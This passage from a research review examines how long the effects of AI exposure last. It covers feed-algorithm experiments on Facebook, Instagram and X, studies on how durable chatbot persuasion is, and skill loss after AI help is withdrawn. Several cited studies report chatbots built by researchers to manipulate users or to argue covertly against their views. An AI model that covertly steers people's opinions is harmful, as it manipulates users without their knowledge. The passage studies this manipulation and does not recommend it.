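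In the basic version of this model, the speed of relearning determines whether a population can return from dependence at all at a given benefit from AI. The speed of forgetting affects only how easily it tips into dependence. If an experiment took AI away from scattered individuals, each would recover, and the researchers would miss the trap. But like Battu's model, this one is not calibrated to data, and adding another mechanism can remove the trap. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) assumes that AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce similar things. If that loss outweighs the effect of fading skills, the population settles at the same mixture of AI users and non-users, whatever its history.

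### Telling the time courses apart

Measuring several times after the AI is withdrawn is more informative than measuring once. If an effect fades with a constant half-life, the gap between former users and people who never had the AI shrinks by the same proportion in each equal interval, whatever its size. If the effect is stored in something like a list of followed accounts, the gap stays level until users change the list, then drops. If there is a threshold, some people recover and others decline, even though their scores were similar at withdrawal. All three patterns can look flat over the first few weeks.

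Retraining shows the difference more clearly. If recovery is just slow, a little extra practice speeds it up a little. If there is a threshold, too little practice has no lasting effect, while slightly more starts a recovery that continues after the practice stops. If the change is stored in follows, the benefit is proportional to the effort, because cancelling half of the follows removes half of the stored change. Battu therefore proposes randomising who gets retraining after the AI is withdrawn.

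Both Battu and Krakauer also suggest raising people's exposure to AI and then lowering it, to see whether their ability follows a different path on the way back. A different path alone would not show that there is a threshold, because anything that responds slowly lags behind a changing cause, and the lag is larger when the cause changes faster. In Lambiotte's simulations, the population's true switching points were 0.82 when the benefit was rising and 0.48 when it was falling. When the benefit changed quickly, the population switched at 1.11 and 0.19, so the gap looked nearly three times as wide as it was. When the benefit changed slowly, the population switched at 0.86 and 0.45. A gap caused only by lag closes as the changes become slower, so if some of the gap remains however slowly exposure changes, there are two stable states.

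Savings can show whether a person who seems to have lost a skill still retains some of it. In *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, Murre and Chessa (2022) describe Ebbinghaus's measure as the time a person saves when relearning something, relative to the time they first needed to learn it. Suppose two people score equally badly on a task without AI. One first learned it in 10 hours and relearns it in 4, while the other needs 10 hours both times. The first person has savings of 60 percent and the second has none, but the test of current performance could not detect this difference.

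## What remains after a feed algorithm is switched off?

Social media feeds are a good place to look for lasting effects in people, because some platforms let users turn the algorithm on or off with one setting, and researchers can randomly assign users to either feed. For years, though, the experiments tested only what happens when the algorithm is switched off.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

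*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-month experiment during the 2020 US election, run in collaboration with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The experiment replaced the algorithmic feeds of some consenting users on both platforms with chronological ones, which put the newest posts first, while other participants kept the algorithm.

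On Facebook, the new feed increased political content by 15 percent and reduced uncivil posts by 43 percent. It increased content from untrustworthy sources by 69 percent, from a low base of 2.6 percent of the feed. These figures come from *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, by CSMaP, the New York University centre that co-led the project. Participants also spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, in issue polarisation (how far apart people stand on policy) or in affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other).

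This null result was precise because the sample was large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations. A shift of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st.

But this null result is about removal, because everyone in the experiment already used Facebook or Instagram, so it compared history AA with history AN. The project's other feed experiments had the same limitation. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes one that cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and had no measurable effect on eight attitudes. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, describes another that removed reshared posts and also left polarisation unchanged.

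The researchers acknowledged that their results did not account for the cumulative effects of years of use, according to Engadget's *New research shows how Meta's algorithms shaped users' 2020 election feeds*. A comment in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* similarly suggests that social media may have created polarisation in the past, even if changing the feeds now would do little to reduce it. Iyer lists two further explanations from the researchers. Three months may be too short, and the participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds, so posts that the algorithm had spread could still reach them.

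### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

Meta also changed the algorithm during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that it had introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election to make untrustworthy news less visible. These measures altered the control group's feed, and the published study did not report them.

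Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views on the algorithmic feed fell by about 24 percent in a period that overlapped with the experiment. The original study had found 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Undoing the whole 24 percent drop would shrink that difference to about 22 percent (0.591 divided by 0.76 is 0.78). The true correction could be smaller, because the drop began nearly six weeks into a thirteen-week study, or larger, because a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the drop. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently.

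The critique mainly concerns what people saw, but it also applies to the results on their attitudes. The control group had an unusually cautious algorithm for about half of the study, so the effect of leaving the ordinary algorithm might have been larger than the measured effect.

### Switching X's algorithm on as well as off

Philine Widmer, who worked on the X experiment, told PsyPost (2026) that earlier research had only switched the algorithm off, for users who might have had it for years. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". Gauthier and colleagues could therefore test both switching the algorithm on and switching it off without the company's help.

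They recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov, and 4,965 completed the study. At the start, 76 percent used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24 percent used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 and paid them $2.50 for taking part. About 85 percent said afterwards that they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

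This produced all four exposure histories, if we count the time just before the experiment as the first period. The table gives the raw results for three political attitudes, in percent. "Republican priorities" is the average share of a person's chosen policy priorities that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime.

| Exposure history | Participants | Republican priorities | Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment |
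|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN: stayed chronological | 626 | 37.8 | 19.6 | 33.4 |
| NA: algorithm switched on | 580 | 42.5 | 25.2 | 40.9 |
| AA: stayed algorithmic | 1,918 | 43.3 | 23.4 | 41.0 |
| AN: algorithm switched off | 1,841 | 44.3 | 22.4 | 40.2 |

People who gained the algorithm ended up about 5 to 7 points more conservative on these measures than people who stayed without it, while people who lost it differed from those who kept it by at most 1 point. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the ranking to the 55th percentile. After switching off, the index was 0.02 standard deviations more conservative, which was not statistically significant. Splitting the sample by party suggests that the effect of switching on came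 from Republicans and Independents, with Democrats hardly affected.

Switching the algorithm on or off didn't change partisanship or affective polarisation, with estimates of −0.004 standard deviations for switching on and 0.002 for switching off. Because gaining X's algorithm didn't raise affective polarisation, the X result gives little reason to suspect that Meta's 2020 experiment missed a lasting increase in it. The evidence for a hidden lasting effect is therefore limited to opinions about policy and current events. Gauthier and colleagues point out, however, that seven weeks may be too short to change something as stable as feelings about a political party.

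### Could switching off have reversed the effect?

A significant effect from switching the algorithm on and a non-significant one from switching it off don't prove that the two effects differ, because the switch-off estimate might be too imprecise to show a reversal. Gauthier and colleagues test the difference formally, and we can check it roughly from the P values they report.

A P value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no real effect. For switching on, the estimate is 0.124 with a P value of 0.004. That P value corresponds to an estimate 2.88 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 0.043. For switching off, the estimate is 0.017 with a P value of 0.453, or 0.75 standard errors, so the standard error is about 0.023. If switching off exactly undid the effect of switching on, the two estimates should add up to roughly zero.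 They add up to 0.141. Since they come from different people, the standard error of the sum is

$$\sqrt{0.043^2 + 0.023^2} \approx 0.049.$$

The sum is therefore about 2.9 standard errors from zero. If the effects were equal and opposite, a sum this far from zero would occur about 4 times in 1,000. The same calculation for other outcomes gives the following results, with effects in standard deviations.

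| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off | P value for an exact reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All policy and news attitudes | +0.124 | +0.017 | 0.004 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.111 | +0.035 | 0.005 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine | +0.123 | +0.007 | 0.01 |
| Following conservative accounts | +0.172 | +0.007 | 0.03 |
| Engagement with X | +0.140 | −0.055 | 0.19 |

So chance is an unlikely explanation for the asymmetry in attitudes, but a partial reversal is harder to rule out. On the combined index, the data fit poorly with a reversal of half the effect but are compatible with a reversal of up to about a quarter. The engagement figures, by contrast, are consistent with a full reversal, as we would expect if how much people use X depends mostly on the feed they have now.

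Slow fading alone would not produce the asymmetry in attitudes, because it would make the effects of switching the algorithm on and off equal in size over the same seven weeks. If both groups of users respond alike, then either something kept influencing opinions after the algorithm was switched off, or long-term users' opinions had already shifted as far as they would and did not shift back.

### The accounts people still follow

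Gauthier and colleagues think the followed accounts cause the effect, based on two further sets of data. The first comes from a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts participants would see under each feed setting. The algorithm made conservative posts 20 percent more likely to appear, posts by political activists 27 percent more likely, and posts by news organisations 58 percent less likely.

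The second is the list of accounts that 2,387 participants followed at the end. Users who had gained the algorithm followed more conservative accounts (by 0.17 standard deviations) and more conservative activists (by 0.18) than those who had stayed without it. They didn't follow significantly more liberal accounts or news outlets. Users who had lost the algorithm followed much the same kinds of accounts as those who had kept it, so there is no sign that they unfollowed accounts they had followed earlier.

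The most direct evidence of a stored state comes from people's chronological feeds, which the extension recorded even while they were using the algorithmic one. Gauthier and colleagues found that, after seven weeks with the algorithm, people's "Following" feeds contained 9 percentage points more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting throughout the study (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5). Conservative accounts made up roughly 24 percent of posts instead of 15. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment. If the algorithm users had switched it off that day, part of its influence on their feed would have remained.

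This finding is about posts, and it rests on only the 599 participants who ran the extension at the end. If their initial feeds were like those of the full sample, about 145 of them had started on the chronological feed, and the estimate compares two halves of that group. All 599 were volunteers who used X on a desktop computer. The experiment shows that the algorithm left changes in people's follow lists, but it doesn't show that those lists kept opinions in place.

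The posts that long-term users saw after switching off the algorithm fit the explanation reasonably well. They got more posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets and fewer from liberal activists, but the share of conservative content, which would matter most for these opinions, didn't change significantly. Gauthier and colleagues urge caution here too because the sample was small.

Among people who had just gained the algorithm, 11.7 percent followed a conservative account, compared with 9.8 percent of those who had it throughout. This fits less well with the idea that follows simply accumulate, since people who have had the algorithm for longer should then follow more of the accounts it promotes. The gap is small enough to be chance, or the two groups may have differed from the start.

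The follow list also complicates audits that measure what an algorithm amplifies by comparing a user's algorithmic feed with their chronological one. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) makes this comparison on X and gives a score of zero when a type of content is equally common in both feeds. But a real user's chronological feed may already reflect the algorithm's influence on whom they follow. Suppose conservative posts make up 27 percent of a user's algorithmic feed and 24 percent of their chronological one. The algorithm then appears to amplify these posts by an eighth. If they would have made up only 15 percent of the chronological feed had the user never had the algorithm, the amplification relative to that baseline is four fifths.

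### Different people in each direction

The study randomized who switched feeds, but not which feed they started with. The onset effect comes from people who had chosen the chronological feed, and the removal effect from people who had chosen the algorithm or never changed the default. Each effect comes from a proper experiment, but the difference between the two could reflect differences between these groups of users instead of the direction of the switch.

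The experiment could have found the same asymmetry even if no effect had persisted. Suppose that people who choose a chronological feed pay close attention to what they read and change their minds easily, while people who keep the default algorithmic feed scroll past political posts without being influenced. Switching the algorithm on would then change the first group's views, but switching it off would not change the second group's, because the algorithm had never affected them.

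The groups differed in ways that Gauthier and colleagues could measure. Users of the chronological feed were on average a year and a half older, more often white (82 percent against 77) and more often college graduates (63 against 56). They also used X more often, and more of them used it for hard news. The results held when the researchers reweighted the participants to make the groups similar in these characteristics. The researchers also used the characteristics to predict which feed each person would have chosen. The effects of switching did not vary significantly with the predicted feed, although they did with the actual feed.

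These checks make some explanations less likely, such as better-educated users responding more strongly. But most of the measured differences were small, so correcting for them could hardly have changed the results. Reweighting also cannot correct for traits that nobody measured. Gauthier and colleagues mention autonomy and a desire for control, which could affect both the choice of feed and the reaction to new content. They also say the sample was too small to test reliably for differences between kinds of users.

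The attitude levels in the table give some evidence that the algorithm's effects persist after it is switched off. On anti-Zelensky sentiment, the three groups that had used the algorithm before or during the study scored between 40 and 41 percent, while the group that had not used it scored 33 percent. People who had lost the algorithm were therefore about 7 points above people who had stayed without it, and close to those who had just gained it. But this 7-point gap is a residual effect only if the two groups would otherwise have held the same views, and they may not have, because they had chosen different feeds before the study began.

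The NN group may not have been free of the algorithm's influence either. The algorithm was the default, so many users of the chronological feed had probably used it at some point. If its effects last, these users should have entered the experiment with some of them, leaving less for another seven weeks of the algorithm to change. Opinions still changed, perhaps because the earlier exposure was brief or X's algorithm had changed since then. The earlier effects may also have faded, which would be evidence against long persistence.

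Dropout is a smaller concern. People who had to change feeds left the study slightly more often than those who didn't (22.7 versus 20.9 percent), but the researchers calculated that selective dropout could not account for their results.

### Nobody switched on and then off

The most direct test of persistence would give people the algorithm, take it away, and check whether the change in their opinions remained. No participant went through this sequence within the trial. The people who lost the algorithm were already using it before the study, so nobody had measured its original effect on them. The people whose opinions measurably changed still had the algorithm when the study ended.

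Some accounts of the study go further. The press release in Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) describes the effects as shown to persist after users return to a chronological feed. Costa's *Does X’s Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, an article from Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, states that the influence persisted when the algorithm was switched off. For opinions, the trial did not observe this persistence, which is an inference from two groups of people. The inference is reasonable because the follow lists supply a mechanism and the failure to reverse is unlikely to be chance.

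How long the effect lasts is also unknown. Celia Díaz Catalán, an outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), notes that it might intensify or weaken over a longer period. Even if users keep their follows, they may stop reading those accounts, or the accounts may stop posting.

### Leaving the platform altogether

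Another way to test the mechanism is to have people deactivate their accounts, which also removes posts from everyone they follow. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this may be why deactivation experiments have found political effects where switching off the algorithm did not. In the first of two experiments they cite, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people in 2018 to leave Facebook for about a month, and political polarisation fell. In the second, as Iyer describes it, researchers had some of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the result missed the researchers' preset significance threshold.

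Neither result is strong support. The 2018 polarisation index included a question about how often people had recently seen news that helped them understand their own side or the other. Leaving Facebook changes the answer almost by definition. Without that question, the effect is half as large and no longer statistically significant. The experiment also found no significant change in affective polarisation.

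Deactivation also removes more than the follow list. People lose their friends' posts, their groups and a source of news, and they gain free time. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a deactivation experiment during the 2022 French presidential election. Together with earlier experiments, it suggests that leaving Facebook raises well-being by about 0.05 standard deviations. Any of these changes might affect someone's politics. A cleaner test of the follow list would reset it and leave the rest of the account unchanged.

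Deactivation experiments are also withdrawal studies. If deactivation has an effect, some of the platform's influence depends on continued use, but a null result would not rule out that the platform had already changed users' beliefs in ways that last after they stop using it.

Changing which posts appear in a feed has worked better than switching off the algorithm in at least one case. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues (2025), who used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in X's algorithmic feed, which changed users' affective polarisation. So existing users' views can still change. This fits the idea that people who switch off the algorithm keep their opinions partly because they keep seeing similar posts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a larger experiment of this kind that randomly assigned participants to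 an unaltered feed or to one of five new rankings, four of them designed to reduce polarisation. Such experiments can identify a better feed for current users, but they can't measure how the old feed had already affected them.

### X since 2023

Work from 2026 suggests that the same experiment might not have the same result today, though it didn't retest political attitudes. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a switch from X's algorithmic feed to a chronological one in many different months. In about a third of them, the chronological feed increased engagement instead of lowering it. An experiment that covers a single summer could therefore get an unusual result, at least for engagement. The simulation counts a user as following someone if the user reposted that person in the previous month, so its follow lists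 renew every month, whereas real follows can be years old.

The algorithm has changed too. *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports on a study of 715 US users. The study found that X tended to show people posts that clashed with their values. When users replied in anger, the algorithm showed them more of these posts. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded that the platform had since cut this kind of content to about a tenth of its former level.

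If the algorithm has since changed, new users now have a different feed from the one the 2023 participants had. Long-time users have the new algorithm too, but the change did not remove the accounts they had followed under the old one.

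## How long does persuasion by a chatbot last?

A conversation with a chatbot ends on its own, so researchers can measure its lasting effect without having to remove the AI. They randomly assign some people to a persuasive conversation and others to a neutral one, then ask both groups for their opinions again weeks or months later. The first group then has history AN, the second has history NN, and the difference between their opinions is the residual effect. The experiment on X's feed could not make this comparison between randomly assigned groups.

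According to *Talk2AI* (2026), which describes a dataset of persuasive conversations, researchers often measure attitudes only right after a single exchange. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), for example, reports how 1,035 people's beliefs changed immediately after they talked to a manipulative chatbot, but its researchers don't know whether the changes lasted for hours, days or weeks. Unlike a withdrawal study, which can miss lasting effects, an immediate survey on its own can overstate a chatbot's lasting influence, because it includes changes that may be gone by the next month.

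### From 12.9 points to 1.9

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, followed people for longer than earlier experiments on chatbot persuasion. In three of their four experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on UK policy. They then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI model or a human who tried to persuade them. Nobody told them which it was. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions.

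The AI was more persuasive than every group of humans. Elite debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more. Its advantage probably came from the amount of information it supplied. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching.

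In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 people rated the same positions again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The table gives the effects in points, relative to the control group.

| Persuader | Right after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later | 95% confidence interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
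| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

At the follow-up, 14 percent of the AI's effect remained, and 5 percent of the humans'. This doesn't show that persuasion by AI fades more slowly, because the confidence intervals run from 3 to 26 percent for the AI and up to 26 percent for the humans. The AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive, but it had started with a larger effect, so some advantage would remain even if both effects had faded at the same rate.

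Hackenburg and colleagues had some reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster. Its long, rapid messages leave people little time to think of objections, and attitudes adopted without much thought tend to be less stable. The follow-up showed no sign of faster fading. The result also makes it less likely that participants had just told the researchers what they wanted to hear, since people would have little reason to keep that up for months.

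The researchers had not registered a plan for the follow-up in advance, and nearly a third of the original participants did not take part in it. People who had talked to an AI returned at the same rate as people who had talked to a human, and the AI's advantage remained after correcting for dropout. Participants also had about four conversations each on average, on different issues, so someone in the control group for one issue could have heard persuasive arguments about another. If those arguments also changed their views on the first issue, the comparison would not capture that change.

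The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI model or a professional canvasser, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. Relative to the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave returning participants another £1 and the same choice, and neither effect was detectable. The gap between the AI and the canvassers had shrunk from 14.7 pence to 1.4, but the confidence interval ran from −2.2 to 5.0, so as much as a third of the original gap might have remained.

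A fundraiser keeps the first donation even if the donor's enthusiasm later fades. Similarly, persuasion the day before an election needs to last only a day to affect who governs for years.

### Fast fading, then slow

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had UK adults discuss political issues with AI models. When the researchers contacted participants again after one month, 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

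An experiment with more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election gave a similar result. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that a pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters almost 4 points towards Trump on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump voters about 2.3 points towards Harris. Roughly a third of the effect remained a month later, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

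If the effect kept fading at that rate, almost nothing would be left after ten months. With 40 percent of it surviving each month, the AI's initial effect of 12.9 points would shrink to 0.13 points after five months and about 0.001 after ten. The follow-up found an effect of 1.9 points, and even the bottom of its confidence interval, 0.4, is well above both figures.

Fading therefore seems to slow down. Most of the change may disappear within weeks while a small part stays for good, or the whole change may keep fading ever more slowly, as in the forgetting curve Ebbinghaus fitted. The table shows the share of the initial effect that each pattern would leave if 40 percent remained after one month. For the forgetting curve, the share is $(1+t)^{-0.55}$, with $t$ in weeks.

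| Pattern | 1 month | 10 months | 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same proportion lost every month | 40% | 0.01% | almost 0 |
| Fast fading down to a permanent 14% | 40% | 14% | 14% |
| Ever slower fading | 40% | 13% | 9% |

The last two patterns fit the existing figures about equally well. They would be hard to distinguish even with another survey at 20 months, because they would differ by less than one point on a 12.9-point effect. The evidence suggests that a small part of the effect lasts for many months, but it can't show that this part is permanent.

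This reasoning also combines two different experiments. The one-month figure, from 2025, came from GPT-4o alone, which used a variety of persuasion strategies. The 2026 experiment used several models, most of them newer and all instructed to rely on information, and covered only ten issues. If the 2026 conversations had a more durable effect from the start, losing 18 percent of the remaining effect each month would also leave 14 percent after ten months. Surveying the same people after one, five and ten months would show whether the fading slows down.

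### Conspiracy theories and textbook myths

Beliefs about facts may last longer than opinions about policy. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to refute that evidence in a three-round conversation that took about eight minutes on average. A control group talked to the AI about a neutral topic.

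In the first experiment, the conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation did, on a scale from 0 to 100. Belief did not change significantly over the next ten days or two months. The estimated change after two months was 0.03 points, with a confidence interval extending a little over 2 points either way. About 14 percent of participants missed the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original beliefs, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

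That result is very different from losing about 60 percent of the effect in one month. One possible reason is that people hear new arguments about taxes or immigration all the time, whereas someone who has learned that a particular piece of evidence is wrong may not come across that evidence again. But the participants, models and questions also differed, so the difference between facts and policies may not be the cause.

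A similar experiment on more ordinary false beliefs found a less lasting effect. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, recruited 375 people who believed at least one myth about psychology, such as the claim that we use only 10 percent of our brains. Some discussed their most strongly held myth with an AI that tried to correct it, some read a textbook-style passage about it, and others had a neutral chat with an AI. These are the average belief ratings, from 0 to 100, of people who completed every survey.

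| Group | Before | Right after | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI correction | 91.2 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| Textbook passage | 92.7 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| Neutral chat | 89.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 75.4 |

After two months, about 55 percent of the AI correction's effect remained. The gap in belief between the corrected group and the neutral group had shrunk from 33 points to 18. Two thirds of that shrinkage came from the neutral group's belief falling, although nobody had tried to correct it, and one third came from the corrected group's belief in the myth rising again. Without the neutral group, nearly 90 percent of the effect would seem to remain, because the corrected group's belief fell by 39 points at first and was still 34 points below its starting level after two months.

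The neutral group may have changed because the researchers had picked each person's highest-rated myth. An unusually high rating is partly chance, so the next rating tends to be lower. Repeated surveys may also have made people doubt the statements or look them up. Dropout also complicates the comparison, since 20 percent of the neutral group had dropped out by two months, compared with 11 percent of the AI group and 8 percent of the textbook group.

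Adjusted for initial belief, the AI's advantage over the textbook was 9.8 points right after the session, 12.2 at ten days and 8.1 at two months. Corbett and Tangen describe the two groups as converging because the difference at two months was no longer statistically significant. The advantage did narrow after ten days, but at two months it was only 1.7 points smaller than at the start. With about 110 people in each of these groups, the experiment was too small to reliably distinguish an 8-point advantage from none.

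### Two weeks without fading?

Some smaller experiments report that a chatbot's influence hardly fades over two weeks, or even grows. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a 9-point scale. For some acts, a chatbot then argued for a more lenient view if the person's rating was above the midpoint, or a stricter one if it was below. Participants discussed other acts with a neutral chatbot.

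Forty-seven people returned two weeks later. Where the chatbot had argued for leniency, the average rating had dropped from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and was 6.81 at the follow-up. The second drop was far from statistically significant, so the experiment is not good evidence that the effect grew. Teng and colleagues nevertheless describe the effect as strengthening, because the standardised effect sizes were larger after two weeks.

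Part of the effect could also be regression to the mean rather than persuasion. People who give an extreme rating once tend to give a less extreme one next time, and the chatbot always argued for a less extreme rating. The control ratings stayed level, but they averaged about 5.5, near the middle of the scale, where upward and downward shifts would largely cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. The influence was also narrow, because an overall effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts had disappeared after two weeks.

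Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, measured the moral leanings of 124 people three times. Participants discussed 20 moral dilemmas with a chatbot that favoured either following rules or producing the best overall consequences, and they judged the same dilemmas alone two weeks later. Over those two weeks, the gap between the two groups' leaning towards rules shrank by about 40 percent, from 0.90 standard deviations to 0.53, and the gap in their leaning towards consequences shrank by about 25 percent, from 0.98 to 0.73, though the researchers describe the fading as slight. The experiment had no group that talked to a neutral chatbot, so it can't show how either group would have changed without moral persuasion.

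*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 400 people, on increasing intellectual humility, the recognition that one's own beliefs may be wrong. A chatbot explained the idea and asked people to apply it to their own lives. Compared with a control conversation, this raised their scores on a questionnaire by 0.19 points on a 7-point scale. The effect was the same size 14 days later, when 346 people responded.

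Here too, the lack of detectable decay does not show that the effect held steady. The confidence interval for the change between the two surveys runs from a loss of 0.09 points to a gain of 0.09, so the effect could have shrunk or grown by as much as half. Participants also rated their own humility after a lesson on why humility is good, so they may have remembered which answers the lesson favoured without becoming more willing to change their minds.

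Other experiments found that effects faded faster over similar periods. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that a five-minute conversation made people feel warmer towards supporters of the other party, but only about 21 percent of the effect remained after a week. This result is more precise than most, because 924 of 1,104 participants returned and the dropout rate did not depend on which conversation they had. Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026) found in *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* that role-playing with a chatbot immediately raised support for refugees by 9.7 points. In a separate experiment with 554 people and a two-week follow-up, the effects were weaker and not statistically significant (P = 0.07).

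The moral and humility experiments therefore don't overturn larger studies' evidence that persuasion fades. They also can't rule out a slow decline. If the effect had a half-life of ten weeks, the loss after two weeks would be too small for any of these experiments to detect reliably.

### Persuasion that never stops

People can talk to a chatbot every day, so the combined effect of many conversations may matter more than the effect of one. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After a month of ordinary use, the chatbot began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users kept the unmodified version.

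After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and weekly surveys showed no clear build-up. At the end, the researchers gave another group a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations.

This was mainly a test of whether covert persuasion reaches people, and it seldom did. Forty percent of users in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Users the chatbot tried to persuade to support the policy had three such conversations on average, and those it tried to persuade to oppose the policy had fewer than two. The mentions were also short, typically 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. With so few mentions, and such short ones, little effect could have accumulated.

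The tenfold difference between covert and open persuasion also depends on timing. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but the covert arguments could be weeks old by the final survey. If the open conversation's effect shrank to 40 percent within a month, as in the experiment with GPT-4o, the difference would be about fourfold. The covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations among users who had an opportunity for a covert argument within 24 hours of the final survey, compared with 0.059 among those who had one within seven days. Fading would produce this pattern, but people who had just discussed the economy with a chatbot may also differ from other users.

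Velez and colleagues directly measured how much the persuasion faded in a side experiment. They paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favourable view of it and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 60 percent of that effect (0.101) remained three weeks later.

The effects of repeated open persuasion may or may not accumulate. If each conversation on an issue left a permanent change of 1.9 points, ten would leave 19 points, more than the immediate effect of a single conversation. But later conversations may repeat arguments the person already knows, and so might only restore what had faded. People also hear from the other side, and a rival's chatbot could undo the change. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) call for experiments on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

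The *Talk2AI* dataset comes closer to such a test, because its participants discussed the same topic with a chatbot over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four AI models. Comparing those groups can show which model persuades more, but not how much four weeks of conversation changes people's views compared with no conversation. A test of accumulation would have to randomly vary the number of persuasive conversations, including zero, then stop them and survey everyone months later, which none of these experiments did.

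It may be difficult to stop participants from using chatbots after a study ends, since they can simply open another one. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment in which patients used a health chatbot whose link expired right after their medical visit. The chatbot still affected medical testing at visits three to six months later. The researchers suggest that one exposure may have changed what patients ask their doctors for, or led them to keep consulting other AI tools on their own. In the second case, the lasting change would be the habit of asking a chatbot, and the effect on testing would depend on advice that patients were still receiving.

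## What happens to people's abilities after AI help is withdrawn?

People often do worse on the day they lose an AI tool, but this may be only because the tool is missing. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), 61 students listed unusual uses for everyday objects, and 31 of them had ChatGPT's help for five days. On the last of those days, the ChatGPT users' lists averaged 39.8 for novelty. The next day, without ChatGPT, they averaged 17.6. Students who had worked without ChatGPT all week averaged 13.0 on that same day, so the former ChatGPT users still scored higher after the drop.

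When former users do worse than people who never had the AI, they may have lost some of their earlier ability, or they may have missed practice that the others got by working without help. Testing both groups before anyone receives the AI helps to distinguish these explanations.

### Minutes after the AI disappears

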